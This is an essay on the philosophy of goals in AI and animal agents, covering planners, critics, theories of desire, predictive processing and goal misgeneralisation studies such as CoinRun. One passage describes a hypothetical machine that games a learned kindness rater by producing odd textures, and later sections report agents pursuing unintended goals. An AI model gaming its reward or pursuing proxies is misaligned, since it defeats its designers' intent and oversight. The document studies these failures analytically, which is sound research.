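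However, an observer can't always distinguish robots with different predictors and evaluators by watching their choices. A second robot might have a predictor that halves the chance of every delivery and an evaluator that scores a parcel at 20. It would also value B at 5 (0.25 × 20). As long as a failed delivery scores 0, it will make the same choices as the original robot on every route. Their choices differ only after learning. Once the second robot has used records of its deliveries to correct its predictor, it values a route with a true chance of 0.2 at 4 and takes it, while the original robot values the same route at 2 and goes to the charger. An engineer who can read the predictor's output directly can tell the robots apart before then.

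Zholus and colleagues varied the predictor in a real system while keeping the scoring method the same. In a simulated kitchen, they put an appliance between the arm and the position it had to reach. The arm got stuck on the wrong side with the smallest predictors but went around with larger ones. On the real robot, the arm reliably kept its gripper closed after a grasp only when the predictor had at least two billion parameters. With smaller predictors, it often dropped the object. The arm's goal picture still showed the same result, but the system was worse at predicting how to get there, which an observer might have mistaken for the arm not wanting to lift anything.

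### The reward signal and Schroeder's theory of desire

The robot's goal might lie in whatever trained its evaluator. LeCun writes that his machine's ultimate goal is to minimise its intrinsic cost over the long run, and the critic exists only to help with that. Byrnes likewise traces every human motive back to signals from the steering subsystem.

But a reward signal arrives after the event, so when the planner compares A with B it has to rely on an estimate, which can be badly wrong. Byrnes gives the example of someone who has never taken cocaine. He may be quite sure that it would feel intensely good and yet not be tempted, because the circuits that score his thoughts learn from experience and hardly at all from reading. If his goal were reward itself, his belief about cocaine ought to tempt him. The robot arm that plans toward a photograph is a simpler counterexample, since it has no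 reward signal.

LeCun's intrinsic cost is harder to dismiss, because the planner can also apply it to imagined states. It then works as an evaluator and affects a choice before any of those states occurs. Whether a component counts as an evaluator depends on what it is doing at the time, whatever its designer called it.

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder connects desire with action, pleasure and reward. He regards only the connection with reward as essential, though he doesn't equate desire with reward. A reward here is something that strengthens a tendency to behave in a certain way. In the version of the theory that he and Nomy Arpaly defend in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), to desire something is for it to be the object of the reward system, which in people relies on the chemical dopamine. When a woman who wants her team to win hears that it has won,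 her representation of the victory acts as a reward. Her desire depends on that link between the representation and the reward system, so she can have it even if she can't do anything to help the team. The theory can therefore make sense of wanting a sunny day, which was awkward for theories that define a desire by the results it brings about.

In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) argues that to desire something is for the reward system to expect it to be rewarding, whereas on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory the system treats the desired thing as a reward when it comes. The two theories differ on the rats that kept working for sucrose after it had made them ill, until they tasted it again. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the rats seem to have lost the desire before they tasted it again, because the sucrose would no longer have acted as a reward. On Pober's theory they still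 had the desire, which fits better with the fact that they kept working.

In LeCun's terms, Pober's theory puts desire close to the critic, while Arpaly and Schroeder's puts it closer to the intrinsic cost. Neither theory attributes desires to the arm with the photograph. That may be right about desire, especially if the question is whether thwarting the arm would harm it, but the arm may still have a goal. Schroeder's case also depends on how the brain works. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls the book a good place to start but finds its bolder claims often questionable.

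### The critic

The evaluator, learned or not, is a stronger candidate, since swapping two of its numbers sent the robot to a different place. (Whether a critic's score is itself a prediction is a separate question.) But a score of 10 makes the parcel something to aim for only because the planner looks for high totals. Suppose an engineer connects the same evaluator to LeCun's actor, which looks for the lowest total. The parcel still scores 10 and being blocked still scores −5, but the robot now chooses A, which is worth 3, over B, which is worth 5. If it found a route that was sure to be blocked, it would choose that over both.

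An evaluator may also give its best score to something the system never considers. Byrnes points out that people can't want something they have never thought of, even if they would love it once they encountered it. If the robot's evaluator would give 50 to a second charger by the loading bay, but the predictor never produces a state that contains one, the robot isn't trying to get one.

It can be hard to say what a score represents. Byrnes imagines that engineers try to make LeCun's machine kind by having people rate videos of its behaviour, training a network on the ratings, and fixing that network in place as part of the intrinsic cost. The machine might then discover that films with certain odd textures score better than any real human happiness, and start making them, because its planner searches for whatever scores best, including things the network scores well by mistake. As with the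 mouse that bites into a yellow sponge, it is unclear whether the machine is trying to make people happy and failing, or trying to make odd textures. A selection theorist can call the high score a mistake, because people's ratings of kindness shaped the network, but someone who looks only at how the machine works now will find nothing in it that treats the score as one.

A score also doesn't show whether the machine values a thing as an end or as a means. Byrnes suspects that the brain has no basic distinction between the two and handles a high-value thought the same way in either case. When he first had a smartphone, he would take it out to check Twitter, and the thought of taking it out was attractive only because of what came next. After a while, reaching for the phone became attractive in itself, and he would do it without knowing why.

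The robot's charger is a similar case. Its score of 5 might come from a fixed cost on low power, or from a critic that has learned that charged robots deliver more parcels. The planner adds it to the total either way. To find out which, we could power the robot by cable, so that it never needs the charger, and let it keep learning. A score that came from the critic should fade, but until it does, the robot will keep visiting the charger with nothing to gain. During that time, the charger is a means if we judge by the score's history, but an end if we judge by its present effect on the robot. LeCun's design keeps fixed and learned costs in separate places, so an engineer could check where the score comes from. Byrnes suggests that a machine might also record how it came to value each thing.

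### The plan and the predictor

The winning plan represents a delivered parcel and controls what the robot does, but it is only the robot's current way of pursuing its goal. Assran and colleagues' arm carries out the first action of its plan, discards the rest and makes a new plan from what it now sees. If the plan were its goal, the arm would get a new goal with every movement, whereas the photograph stays the same from one plan to the next. The planner also evaluates hundreds of actions that it rejects, and their predicted results represent outcomes that the arm is not trying to bring about.

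The predictor alone has the weakest claim to be where the goal lies. Without a photograph, the arm's predictor can predict what would follow from any movement but gives no reason to make one. The same predictor would serve the opposite task, such as taking the cup back off the shelf, if the photograph were different.

The predictor's side of the system does help determine the goal, however, because it supplies the descriptions that the evaluator compares. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, the encoder, which is the network that produces the embeddings, keeps only what affects the next state. If a mug's colour never affects what happens, the encoder may drop the colour. A photograph of a red mug on a shelf would then set the same goal as a photograph of a blue one, even if the user cared about the colour.

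Byrnes raises a related difficulty in a reply to a reader of his essay on LeCun. The machine's description of the world changes as it learns, but its intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed. If a number that used to stand for a low battery came to stand for a dark room, the unchanged cost would make the machine avoid dark rooms, and its goal would have changed.

Byrnes also thinks it matters that the world model and the critic are separate data structures, and that engineers know where each one is and how it changes. Another reader objects that the labels are misleading, since a component called the world model may come to do some of the evaluating unless training prevents it. Byrnes answers that he could explain what the machine would do even if its parts had arbitrary names, though he prefers the normal ones. An engineer can at least use the labels to decide where to start looking, but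 she still has to change each part and see what happens.

### The whole loop

The remaining answer is that the goal belongs to the system as a whole. The robot is trying to deliver the parcel because its predictor links certain actions to a delivered parcel, its evaluator gives that outcome a high score, and its planner acts on high scores. None of the three would have the goal on its own. Dennett could accept this answer more easily than the others, since he attributes goals to whole systems and doesn't expect to find them in the parts. But here the attribution also depends on how the parts work together, which his theory does not require.

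The goal lies in the whole system, but the parts contribute to it in different ways. If we change the scores, or what the scored descriptions stand for, the robot pursues something else. If we give it a worse predictor or a planner that considers fewer options, it will usually pursue the same thing less well. If we disconnect the reward signal after training, nothing changes at first, though a critic that keeps learning may drift. So the evaluator and the descriptions it scores determine which goal the robot has, but the robot needs the loop to have a goal at all.

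The boundary of the loop is not always obvious. The arm that works from photographs has no goal until a user gives it one, and then it pursues that goal without further help, correcting its course. LeCun's machine would contain more of the process, because the configurator would choose the subgoals and the fixed cost functions would always be present.

LeCun's machine could also act without using the loop. Once it had trained a policy to deliver parcels, it could make its usual round without using its world model or cost module, as the man did on his way to the office. On the stricter view, it would not then be acting for the sake of the delivery. It might still have the goal in the way that a man absorbed in his driving still wants to go to the shops, provided that a locked door would make it use the world model and cost module again.

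## Whether evaluation is a different kind of state from prediction

A robot's critic might score the charger highly because charged robots deliver more parcels. In one sense, that score is a forecast. The critic learned it by estimating how much reward would follow, and it is wrong if less reward follows, so it looks like a descriptive state. But the score also makes the robot go to the charger, as a directive state would. If the score is only a forecast, a machine with a predictor and an evaluator may have just one kind of state, because its evaluator is a second predictor that predicts reward.

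### One update of a critic

Many critics learn by temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate as soon as the next thing happens, without waiting for the final result. An example from de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, involves a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. Let V(sound) be the total reward the mouse expects after the sound, r the reward it gets next, and V(cheese) the reward it expects after the cheese. The error in its expectation is

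δ = r + V(cheese) − V(sound).

The mouse then adds some fraction of δ, say half, to V(sound).

Suppose the cheese is worth 1, nothing follows it, and the sound is new to the mouse. On the first trial, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so V(sound) rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second, δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(sound) rises to 0.75. Now a light comes on just before the sound. No cheese comes straight after the light, but the sound does, so the update uses V(sound) to correct V(light). For the light, δ = 0 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, and V(light) rises to 0.375. If the experimenter then withholds the cheese, δ for the sound is −0.75, and V(sound) falls back to 0.375. Dopamine activity appears to track this error.

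### A forecast that steers

Everything in the update supports the descriptive reading. The mouse changes the number to fit what happens, just as Anscombe's detective corrects his list to fit the purchases. De Font-Reaulx compares reward signals to signals from the retina. A retinal signal helps the brain estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the signal. Similarly, he thinks a reward signal is evidence about "basic value", the quantity that the mind tries to increase. Other evidence can also change the estimate of basic value. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. The online essay *Pleasure and Desire* argues that desires in general have correctness conditions, because they represent how good or bad the options are for the creature.

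De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. In his example, Kurt tries to be as holy as possible, and we can explain everything he does even if nothing is holy. So the account of what Kurt's estimates are about already depends on their power to motivate him.

The directive reading starts from the power of the critic's scores to guide the robot's actions. Suppose an engineer disconnects the robot's critic from its planner and connects it to a screen in a control room. The critic forecasts reward as accurately as before, but its scores no longer affect what the robot does. So how the critic learned its scores doesn't settle whether they direct anything. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that acts on its desires while a "demon" keeps adjusting those desires to match a reward function. The demon's adjustments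 make each desire an estimate, but the desire also makes the agent choose one thing over another.

The descriptive and directive readings both seem to be right, because they concern different contents. A V(sound) of 0.75 describes how much reward is likely to follow the sound, and it directs the mouse to seek out the sound. It does not direct the mouse to bring about a reward of exactly 0.75, since the mouse will do nothing to prevent a larger one. A hen's food call similarly describes where food is and directs her chicks to come.

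This double role complicates the distinction between having a bad goal and having a false belief. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that a drone is dangerous if its goal is to deliver a bomb, but also if its goal is to deliver a pizza and its map marks a highway as the address. When a critic gives a bad outcome a high score, it may have predicted the reward wrongly, or it may have correctly predicted a reward that the designers should not have offered. More training can correct a wrong prediction, but if the reward is at fault, it will only make the critic give bad outcomes high scores more reliably.

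### Butlin's conditions

A fuller account of what makes a state evaluative comes from Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk at UMass Amherst's *First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in May 2026. His subject is experiences that feel good or bad. Philosophers disagree over whether such an experience describes a thing as good or commands more of it, and Butlin sets the dispute aside because both sides can agree on what the experience does. Apart from being conscious, he proposes, the state must do three things:

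1. pick out an action, a state or a stimulus, whether present or imagined,
2. motivate a response that takes a stance toward that thing, perhaps by changing what the system learns, and
3. feed into further cognition instead of causing an action directly.

For example, someone who touches a bruise stops touching it, and someone who sees a rearing cobra backs away. These responses are against the touching and the cobra. A woman who turns left at a junction purely out of habit also responds to the junction, but turning left is neither for nor against it. Butlin is tentative about the third condition and thinks the second needs a more complete account.

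Butlin applies the conditions to three artificial cases. AlphaGo's value network scores positions that might arise later in a game of Go, and the program becomes more likely to make moves that lead to positions with good scores. He counts these scores as candidates for evaluative states, though he does not claim they are conscious. The network needs no reward signal during play. Its scores are also predictions, because it was trained to estimate who would win, so a state can be a prediction and still meet all three conditions.

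A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the future reward for each possible action, and the system usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Butlin compares these estimates to feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the evaluation and don't feed into further cognition. The difference between this case and AlphaGo is small. If an engineer added a module that weighed the DQN's estimates against the battery power each action would use, the estimates would feed into further processing, although the network that produced them would be the same.

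The remaining case is a network that never receives its reward as an input. It processes an image and produces an action, and the training algorithm then adjusts its weights according to the reward. The reward comes too late to affect how the network processed the image. Butlin concludes that the reward gave the network no good or bad experience of the image, assuming that any such experience would have to occur during the processing. The argument doesn't apply to algorithm distillation, a method in which a network's input includes its earlier actions and the rewards they brought. That network can relate its actions to their rewards and change how it acts.

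Some people would reject all such candidates because they think only living, self-maintaining things have interests, so nothing could be good or bad for a machine. Butlin replies that animals have good and bad experiences connected with events outside their own bodies, such as reproduction. He argues that a machine could replicate the internal processes behind those experiences, and that experience depends on what goes on inside a system. Opponents will dispute the last premise. Enactivists tie experience to the upkeep of a living body, and selection theorists think that two systems can be identical inside and still differ in what their states are about. Even if Butlin is right, he has shown only that a machine could have states that evaluate, not that anything really is good for it.

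### Goals as predictions

A more radical view removes the evaluator. According to predictive processing theories, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will detect and tries to reduce the error in those predictions. It can revise a prediction or act to make it come true, and neuroscientists call the second option active inference. To lift an arm, for instance, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive.

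Critics object that a creature built this way should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing there would ever surprise it. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that a creature has optimistic predictions, such as that its blood sugar will be adequate, which persist even through a famine. In the dark room it gets hungry, which contradicts the prediction, and it has to go out and eat to remove the error.

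Whether a prediction leads someone to change the world or is revised to fit it depends on the prediction's precision, the weight the brain gives it against incoming evidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a girl who sees herself as brilliant at maths, discovers that she isn't, and lowers her expectations. Her self-image, which had worked as a goal, now works as a belief. They hold that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

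Newer versions of the theory give goals a precise form. As Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explain, the agent scores each course of action by its expected free energy,

G = ambiguity + risk,

and the lower the score, the more likely it is to choose that course. Ambiguity is lower for actions that should leave the agent better informed. Risk measures how far the outcomes it predicts are from the outcomes it prefers, and the usual formula is

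risk = Σ q(o) log₂[q(o)/p(o)].

Here q(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes that course of action, and p(o) is the probability that its preferences assign to o. The goal is the whole distribution p.

Suppose that an agent likes coffee and its preferences give coffee a probability of 0.9. In a dark room it is certain to get none, so the risk is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. A café that serves coffee 80 percent of the time has a risk of

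0.8 log₂(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.06 bits.

If the two are equally ambiguous, the agent goes to the café, even though it could predict the dark room perfectly.

Under this formula, the agent does best when its chance of coffee is exactly 0.9. A café that always served coffee would therefore have a risk of log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, which is worse than the unreliable café's. A critic that scored coffee above no coffee would instead rank the reliable café first. A modeller can avoid the problem by setting the preferred probability very close to 1, but then p no longer resembles a realistic expectation about a world in which cafés run out of coffee.

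### Whether desires survive

Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that the dark room is a serious problem, and that the proposed solutions either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation. He also mentions that if a creature perceives whatever it currently predicts, then one that acts by predicting its goal would have to hallucinate having reached it. In a later letter, Klein (2020) adds in *Predictive Processing* that correcting errors can be slow. A parent who learns only that a toddler has refused the kiwi, then the toast, then the Vegemite may need many attempts to find a meal the toddler will accept, and an animal facing a lion doesn't have that long.

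The hallucination problem has a counterpart in ordinary movement. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, point out that a single state can't represent both where a woman's hand is now, on her lap, and where she wants it, around a mug. For the prediction of holding the mug to control her arm, the brain has to give less weight to the evidence of where her hand is. Yet people can see their hand going off course and correct it mid-reach. The brain must therefore track both where the hand is and where it should go at the same time, at least at some levels.

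Yon and colleagues also cite addiction, since some people feel compelled to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy. This is weaker evidence, because a defender of predictive processing could say that an addict predicts both that he will take the drug and that he won't enjoy it, and these predictions don't conflict.

Junker and colleagues describe another of Klein's arguments, about learning what to want. Suppose a woman drinks because she predicts that she drinks water when thirsty. The prediction must resist evidence, or she would learn from a long thirst that she doesn't drink. But when she learns that the water is contaminated, she has to give the prediction up. Building every such exception into the prediction would require an endless list. It is much simpler to say that she still believes the same things about thirst and taps but no longer wants this water.

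Junker and colleagues think that expected free energy solves these problems by bringing desires back. In standard versions, the agent has three tables of probabilities: one for what it expects to observe in each situation, one for how its actions change the situation, and one for its preferences. An agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue can learn to expect blue everywhere and still prefer red. The preference table works as a desire because it guides the agent's choices and the agent doesn't revise it to fit what it sees. Defenders of the theory call preferences "prior beliefs", but in this branch of mathematics a belief is any probability distribution, including one that the agent tries to make the world fit.

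The reply depends on how the agent learns its preferences. In simulations by Noor Sajid and colleagues, an agent came to prefer whatever it observed most often. When obstacles were more common than the intended goal, it learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and decides he must love it. An agent that learns this way will end up wanting what it expects, even if it keeps separate tables for preferences and predictions. The theory therefore has trouble explaining how people come to want things they rarely get while keeping a single rule for all learning.

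### Goals that shape the description

Even if desires are not a kind of prediction, the two kinds of state may not be independent. In most reinforcement learning, the designer first decides how to describe situations and then says which are rewarding. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that both the descriptions and the rewards come from the goal. They take the idea from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group different objects together as cups because they all serve our purpose of drinking.

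In their theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. The agent treats two distributions as the same state if its goal ranks them equally. Suppose there are six ways to walk to the park. Someone who only wants to get there can treat all six as one state. If she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. Her new goal changes both what she prefers and which differences she notices. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, similarly places some of a person's values in how that person divides up the possibilities, not only in how they score them.

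The evidence so far is modest. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, reanalysed an experiment in which rats smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar solution. The researchers assumed that each rat's goal was some mixture of larger drinks, shorter waits and a preference for one side, and found the mixture that best fitted its choices. The goals fitted to the rats gave more weight to large drinks and short waits than those fitted to simulated rats that chose at random. The paper presents reaction times for only one rat, and these varied with the state the theory assigned to the rat. The theory can therefore describe the behaviour, but a model with separate descriptions and values might describe it equally well.

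The theory also leaves part of the agent's description of the world independent of its goal. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which it uses to predict what experiences a course of action would produce. The woman's goal can determine whether she distinguishes the café route from the others, but it doesn't affect whether a fallen tree blocks that route, and she won't get coffee if she ignores the tree because it has nothing to do with coffee.

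### Evidence for one system or two

If predictions and evaluations are separate states, it should be possible to change either without changing the other. The robot that chose between its charger and a parcel clearly meets this condition, since an engineer can swap two of its scores without changing its predictor. Rats come close to meeting it. Illness made food pellets unattractive to them without erasing what they knew about the lever, and free pellets weakened the link between lever and food while the food stayed attractive. These results count against the view that a single state both predicts and evaluates. They don't count against writing a goal as a probability distribution, provided that the agent stores and learns it separately from its predictions.

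Preferences and expectations also change in different ways, which is evidence that different processes produce them. A man who eats in a bad canteen every day usually comes to expect bad food but goes on wanting something better. If a single process produced both, he would come to want bad food as he came to expect it. One mouthful of spoiled fish may also put him off fish for years, even though nearly all the fish he has eaten was good.

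Amir and colleagues predict that brain regions which seem to encode either the situation or its value will turn out to encode both, which would favour a closer connection between prediction and evaluation. They cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex that contain both kinds of information. That isn't enough to show a single kind of state, because the same cells can carry two signals that vary independently. A better test would be to change only the goal, for instance by making a hungry rat thirsty, and see whether the rat's knowledge of the routes to food changes too. If the rat can use those routes as soon as it is hungry again, it probably kept that knowledge separate from its goal.

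Researchers can look for the same separation inside artificial networks. AI Beat (2026) reports that Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov used rewards and punishments to train language models in a maze whose contents had no good or bad meaning. The patterns of internal activity for rewarded and punished paths were nearly opposite. In unrelated language tasks, the punishment pattern made the models more likely to produce words associated with failure. The researchers concluded that the training had used a contrast between good and bad that the models already contained. Its effect on unrelated tasks suggests that the models represent how well things are going separately from what is happening. But this representation might only be a forecast of success or failure. To show that it also works as a directive, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model then pursued different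 outcomes.

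## Whose goal it is: training, designers and users

Even if a model did have a directive state of this kind, the goal might not be its own. People decide what to reward a model for and what to use it for, so its goal might derive entirely from their intentions, as the meaning of a shopping list derives from the intentions of the person who wrote it. Whether a machine can have an underived goal therefore depends on whether training can produce one without relying on anyone's intentions.

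### Learning what an action leads to

Fred Dretske, who held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, also proposed a theory of agency. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out its conditions for a system to act:

1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to respond in a certain way when it is in that state.
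3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Pecking in that state brings food, so the state comes to cause pecking.

Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets them. During training, AlexNet received a picture and assigned a probability to each of 1,000 labels. The training algorithm compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more probable. As a result, a pattern of activity that correlated with pandas came to cause the answer "panda". Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Its function is to classify pictures, but a heart also has a function without having a goal.

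AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. DQN learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. Its feedback was the change in the game score, which didn't reveal the best move. Each move also affected what appeared on the screen next.

Suppose a door on the left gives 1 point and ends the game, while a door on the right gives no points but leads to a chest worth 10. The network's estimates for all three actions start at 0, and each correction removes half of the error. One try raises the left door's estimate to 0.5. The first trip through the right door leaves that door's estimate at 0, but opening the chest raises the chest's estimate to 5. On the second trip, the error for the right door is 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, so its estimate rises to 2.5. The left door's estimate can never exceed 1, so the network now ranks the right door higher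 because it leads to the chest.

Butlin argues from this difference to a claim about goals:

1. Learning from feedback, like natural selection, keeps features of a system because of their effects, and so gives those features functions.
2. Supervised and reinforcement learning both do this, and both can meet Dretske's conditions.
3. Supervised learning keeps whatever produces the correct output for each input taken separately.
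4. Reinforcement learning keeps outputs because they contribute to reward over a whole series of exchanges with the environment.
5. Only in the second case can we explain the outputs by an outcome that the system as a whole promotes, and a system with such an outcome has a goal.

A system that has stopped learning still has its goal, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not at first be an agent. A rat that presses a lever out of habit could still have a goal in his sense, because he is not trying to explain what it is to have a goal in mind or to separate goal-directed actions from habits.

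His theory has an awkward consequence for planners. Butlin denies that a robot is an agent if programmers give it a complete map and it works out its routes without learning anything, yet he counts DQN as an agent even though it doesn't look ahead when it chooses a move. On the stricter view, which requires a represented outcome to guide the action, the planner has the better claim. Butlin objects that theories based on present reasoning have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither reasons much before it responds. A defender of the stricter view could accept that neither has a goal in the strict sense, and that their training differed in an important way.

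### Copying a system that has a goal

Engineers can use supervised learning to copy DQN. They record which move it makes on each screen, then train a second network using those moves as the correct answers. If the training goes well enough, the two networks play identically.

Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent. The original was trained on the results of its moves, whereas the copy was trained to give the move labelled correct for each picture. The usefulness of the moves helps explain the copy's behaviour only by explaining where the copy's training data came from.

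On the stricter view, the robot that looked up a planner's moves in a table also lacked a goal, but because nothing in it represented the outcome. The two reasons lead to different verdicts if the copy does more than memorise. Suppose engineers train a network to imitate a planner in so many mazes that the easiest way to match it is to learn to search mazes. The network might then represent the exit and choose steps that lead there. If so, it would have a goal on the stricter view. It still wouldn't have one on Butlin's view, because its training never depended on where its own steps led. The stricter view seems more plausible here, since the network could find its way out of a maze that neither it nor the planner had seen.

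### Goals that belong to people

Theories of ordinary artifacts offer other sources for a machine's function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists designers' intentions, users' practices, a thing's role in a larger system, and its history of selection and use. Butlin relies on the last.

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, relies mainly on the first. She allows that AI systems can be agents in a minimal sense and can set sub-goals for themselves, but argues that their overall goals belong to the people who design and approve them. One of her examples is an app that monitors its users' mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when its information is unclear. Popa argues that a full explanation of this has to include the designers' aim of encouraging people to seek help, as well as the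 workings of the software. Even if scientists built artificial organisms that could reproduce, she thinks the offspring would exist to serve the research project, perhaps because breeding them cost less than building each generation from scratch.

Popa's main concern is responsibility. Some philosophers fear that nobody will be responsible for what a learning machine does, because its programmers can't foresee or control each step. She considers a Mars rover that learns to explore and falls into a hole, and a toy robot that learns to race around an apartment and injures a child. The rover failed to do what its designers wanted. The toy may have entertained the child, as its designers wanted, but it broke a safety norm that they should have built in. In both cases, Popa traces responsibility to people by asking what the machine was for.

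Tracing a system's goal to its designers and users is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't show that the goal belongs only to people. If a man trains his dog to attack burglars and it bites the postman, the dog wanted to bite even though the man is responsible.

### Roman concrete

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, also appeals to people's intentions. It is about what the internal states of AI systems represent. It proposes that a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting the next word.

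It is harder to see how the parts of a neural network could get functions this way, because training produces those parts and engineers often don't know what they do. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argued that such parts have no functions derived from intentions. As the conference paper reports the argument, engineers would need beliefs about how the parts work to give them such functions, and they don't have those beliefs.

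The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates help it do so. The paper concludes that forming plates is the minerals' function. In general, a part's function is whatever it does that helps the whole system do what people use it for. If a part's function is to carry information about something and it fails to do so, it misrepresents that thing.

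Appealing to a system's deployment function is a good answer to the demand that engineers understand the parts, but it explains what the system is supposed to do, not what it is trying to do. Concrete, for example, has a deployment function but no goal. An account of goals based on deployment would also need a theory of trying, such as the stricter view.

### When training and use come apart

Suppose a company trains a robot to clear red balls from a sports hall, rewarding it for each ball it drops in a bin. A farmer buys the robot and uses it to pick tomatoes. It works well until a child leaves a red ball among the plants, and the robot picks the ball.

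On Butlin's theory, the robot has succeeded with the ball and makes its mistakes with tomatoes, because training preserved its behaviour for what that behaviour achieved with balls. The farmer's purpose makes no difference unless the robot keeps learning from new rewards. Popa would presumably say that the robot did what its designers had in mind but failed to serve the farmer's goal. If Hurshman is right, the farmer's intentions can't give the detector inside the robot a function, so they can't make its response to the ball an error.

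The deployment view gives two answers, because the company designed the robot for balls and the farmer uses it for tomatoes. The conference paper seems to favour the farmer's use. It argues that researchers who study the insides of AI systems usually want to know how a system's parts contribute to the tasks people now use the system for. On that reading, the detector misrepresents the ball as a tomato. Which states count as correct or mistaken changed when the farmer bought the robot, as it did for the drinks machine when its new owners set it up in Panama.

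The farmer's purpose may explain why picking the ball counts as an error, but it doesn't help us predict that the robot will pick it. To predict that, we need to know what the robot's training has made it respond to.

### CoinRun

The best-known case of a machine's behaviour departing from its training objective comes from a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to cross levels full of enemies and obstacles from left to right. A coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end. Touching it ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

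They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. If the agent had blundered into the first pit, that would have shown a loss of skill instead. When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin far less often.

In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless. It acted as if collecting keys were a goal in itself, although keys had been worth collecting only to open chests.

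Later work made the CoinRun result more precise. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced it and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to get coins anywhere. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a program that pressed right and sometimes jumped, regardless of what was on the screen. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

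Armstrong and colleagues used their own company's method to generate two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, either reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After that choice and some further training, their agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 65.42 percent for an agent that gave equal weight to both hypotheses. The original training had fitted both hypotheses equally well, so the agent needed information from outside that training to identify the one its designers meant.

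### Whether early goals survive later training

A larger experiment suggests that such goals follow a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Twelve learned to seek one object, and the other 96 then had a second stage of training that rewarded them for reaching a different one. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

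The agents could have behaved erratically, since nothing in their training had told them how to choose. Instead, giving each object a single score was enough to predict most of an agent's choices. The formula was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If a cross scores 1 more than a ring, the agent should choose the cross about 73 percent of the time. If the ring also scores 1 more than a diamond, the agent should choose the cross over the diamond about 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs.

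The agents' choices also depended on their whole training history. Features of the first object stayed attractive after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. If both objects were red, the agent came to value red more and learned less about the second object's shape. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what an agent sought.

Suppose one company trains an agent to seek crosses, and another buys it and trains it to seek rings. The agent still sometimes heads for crosses, though the buyer may not know about the earlier training. That tendency comes from the agent's history and serves no purpose of the people who now use it.

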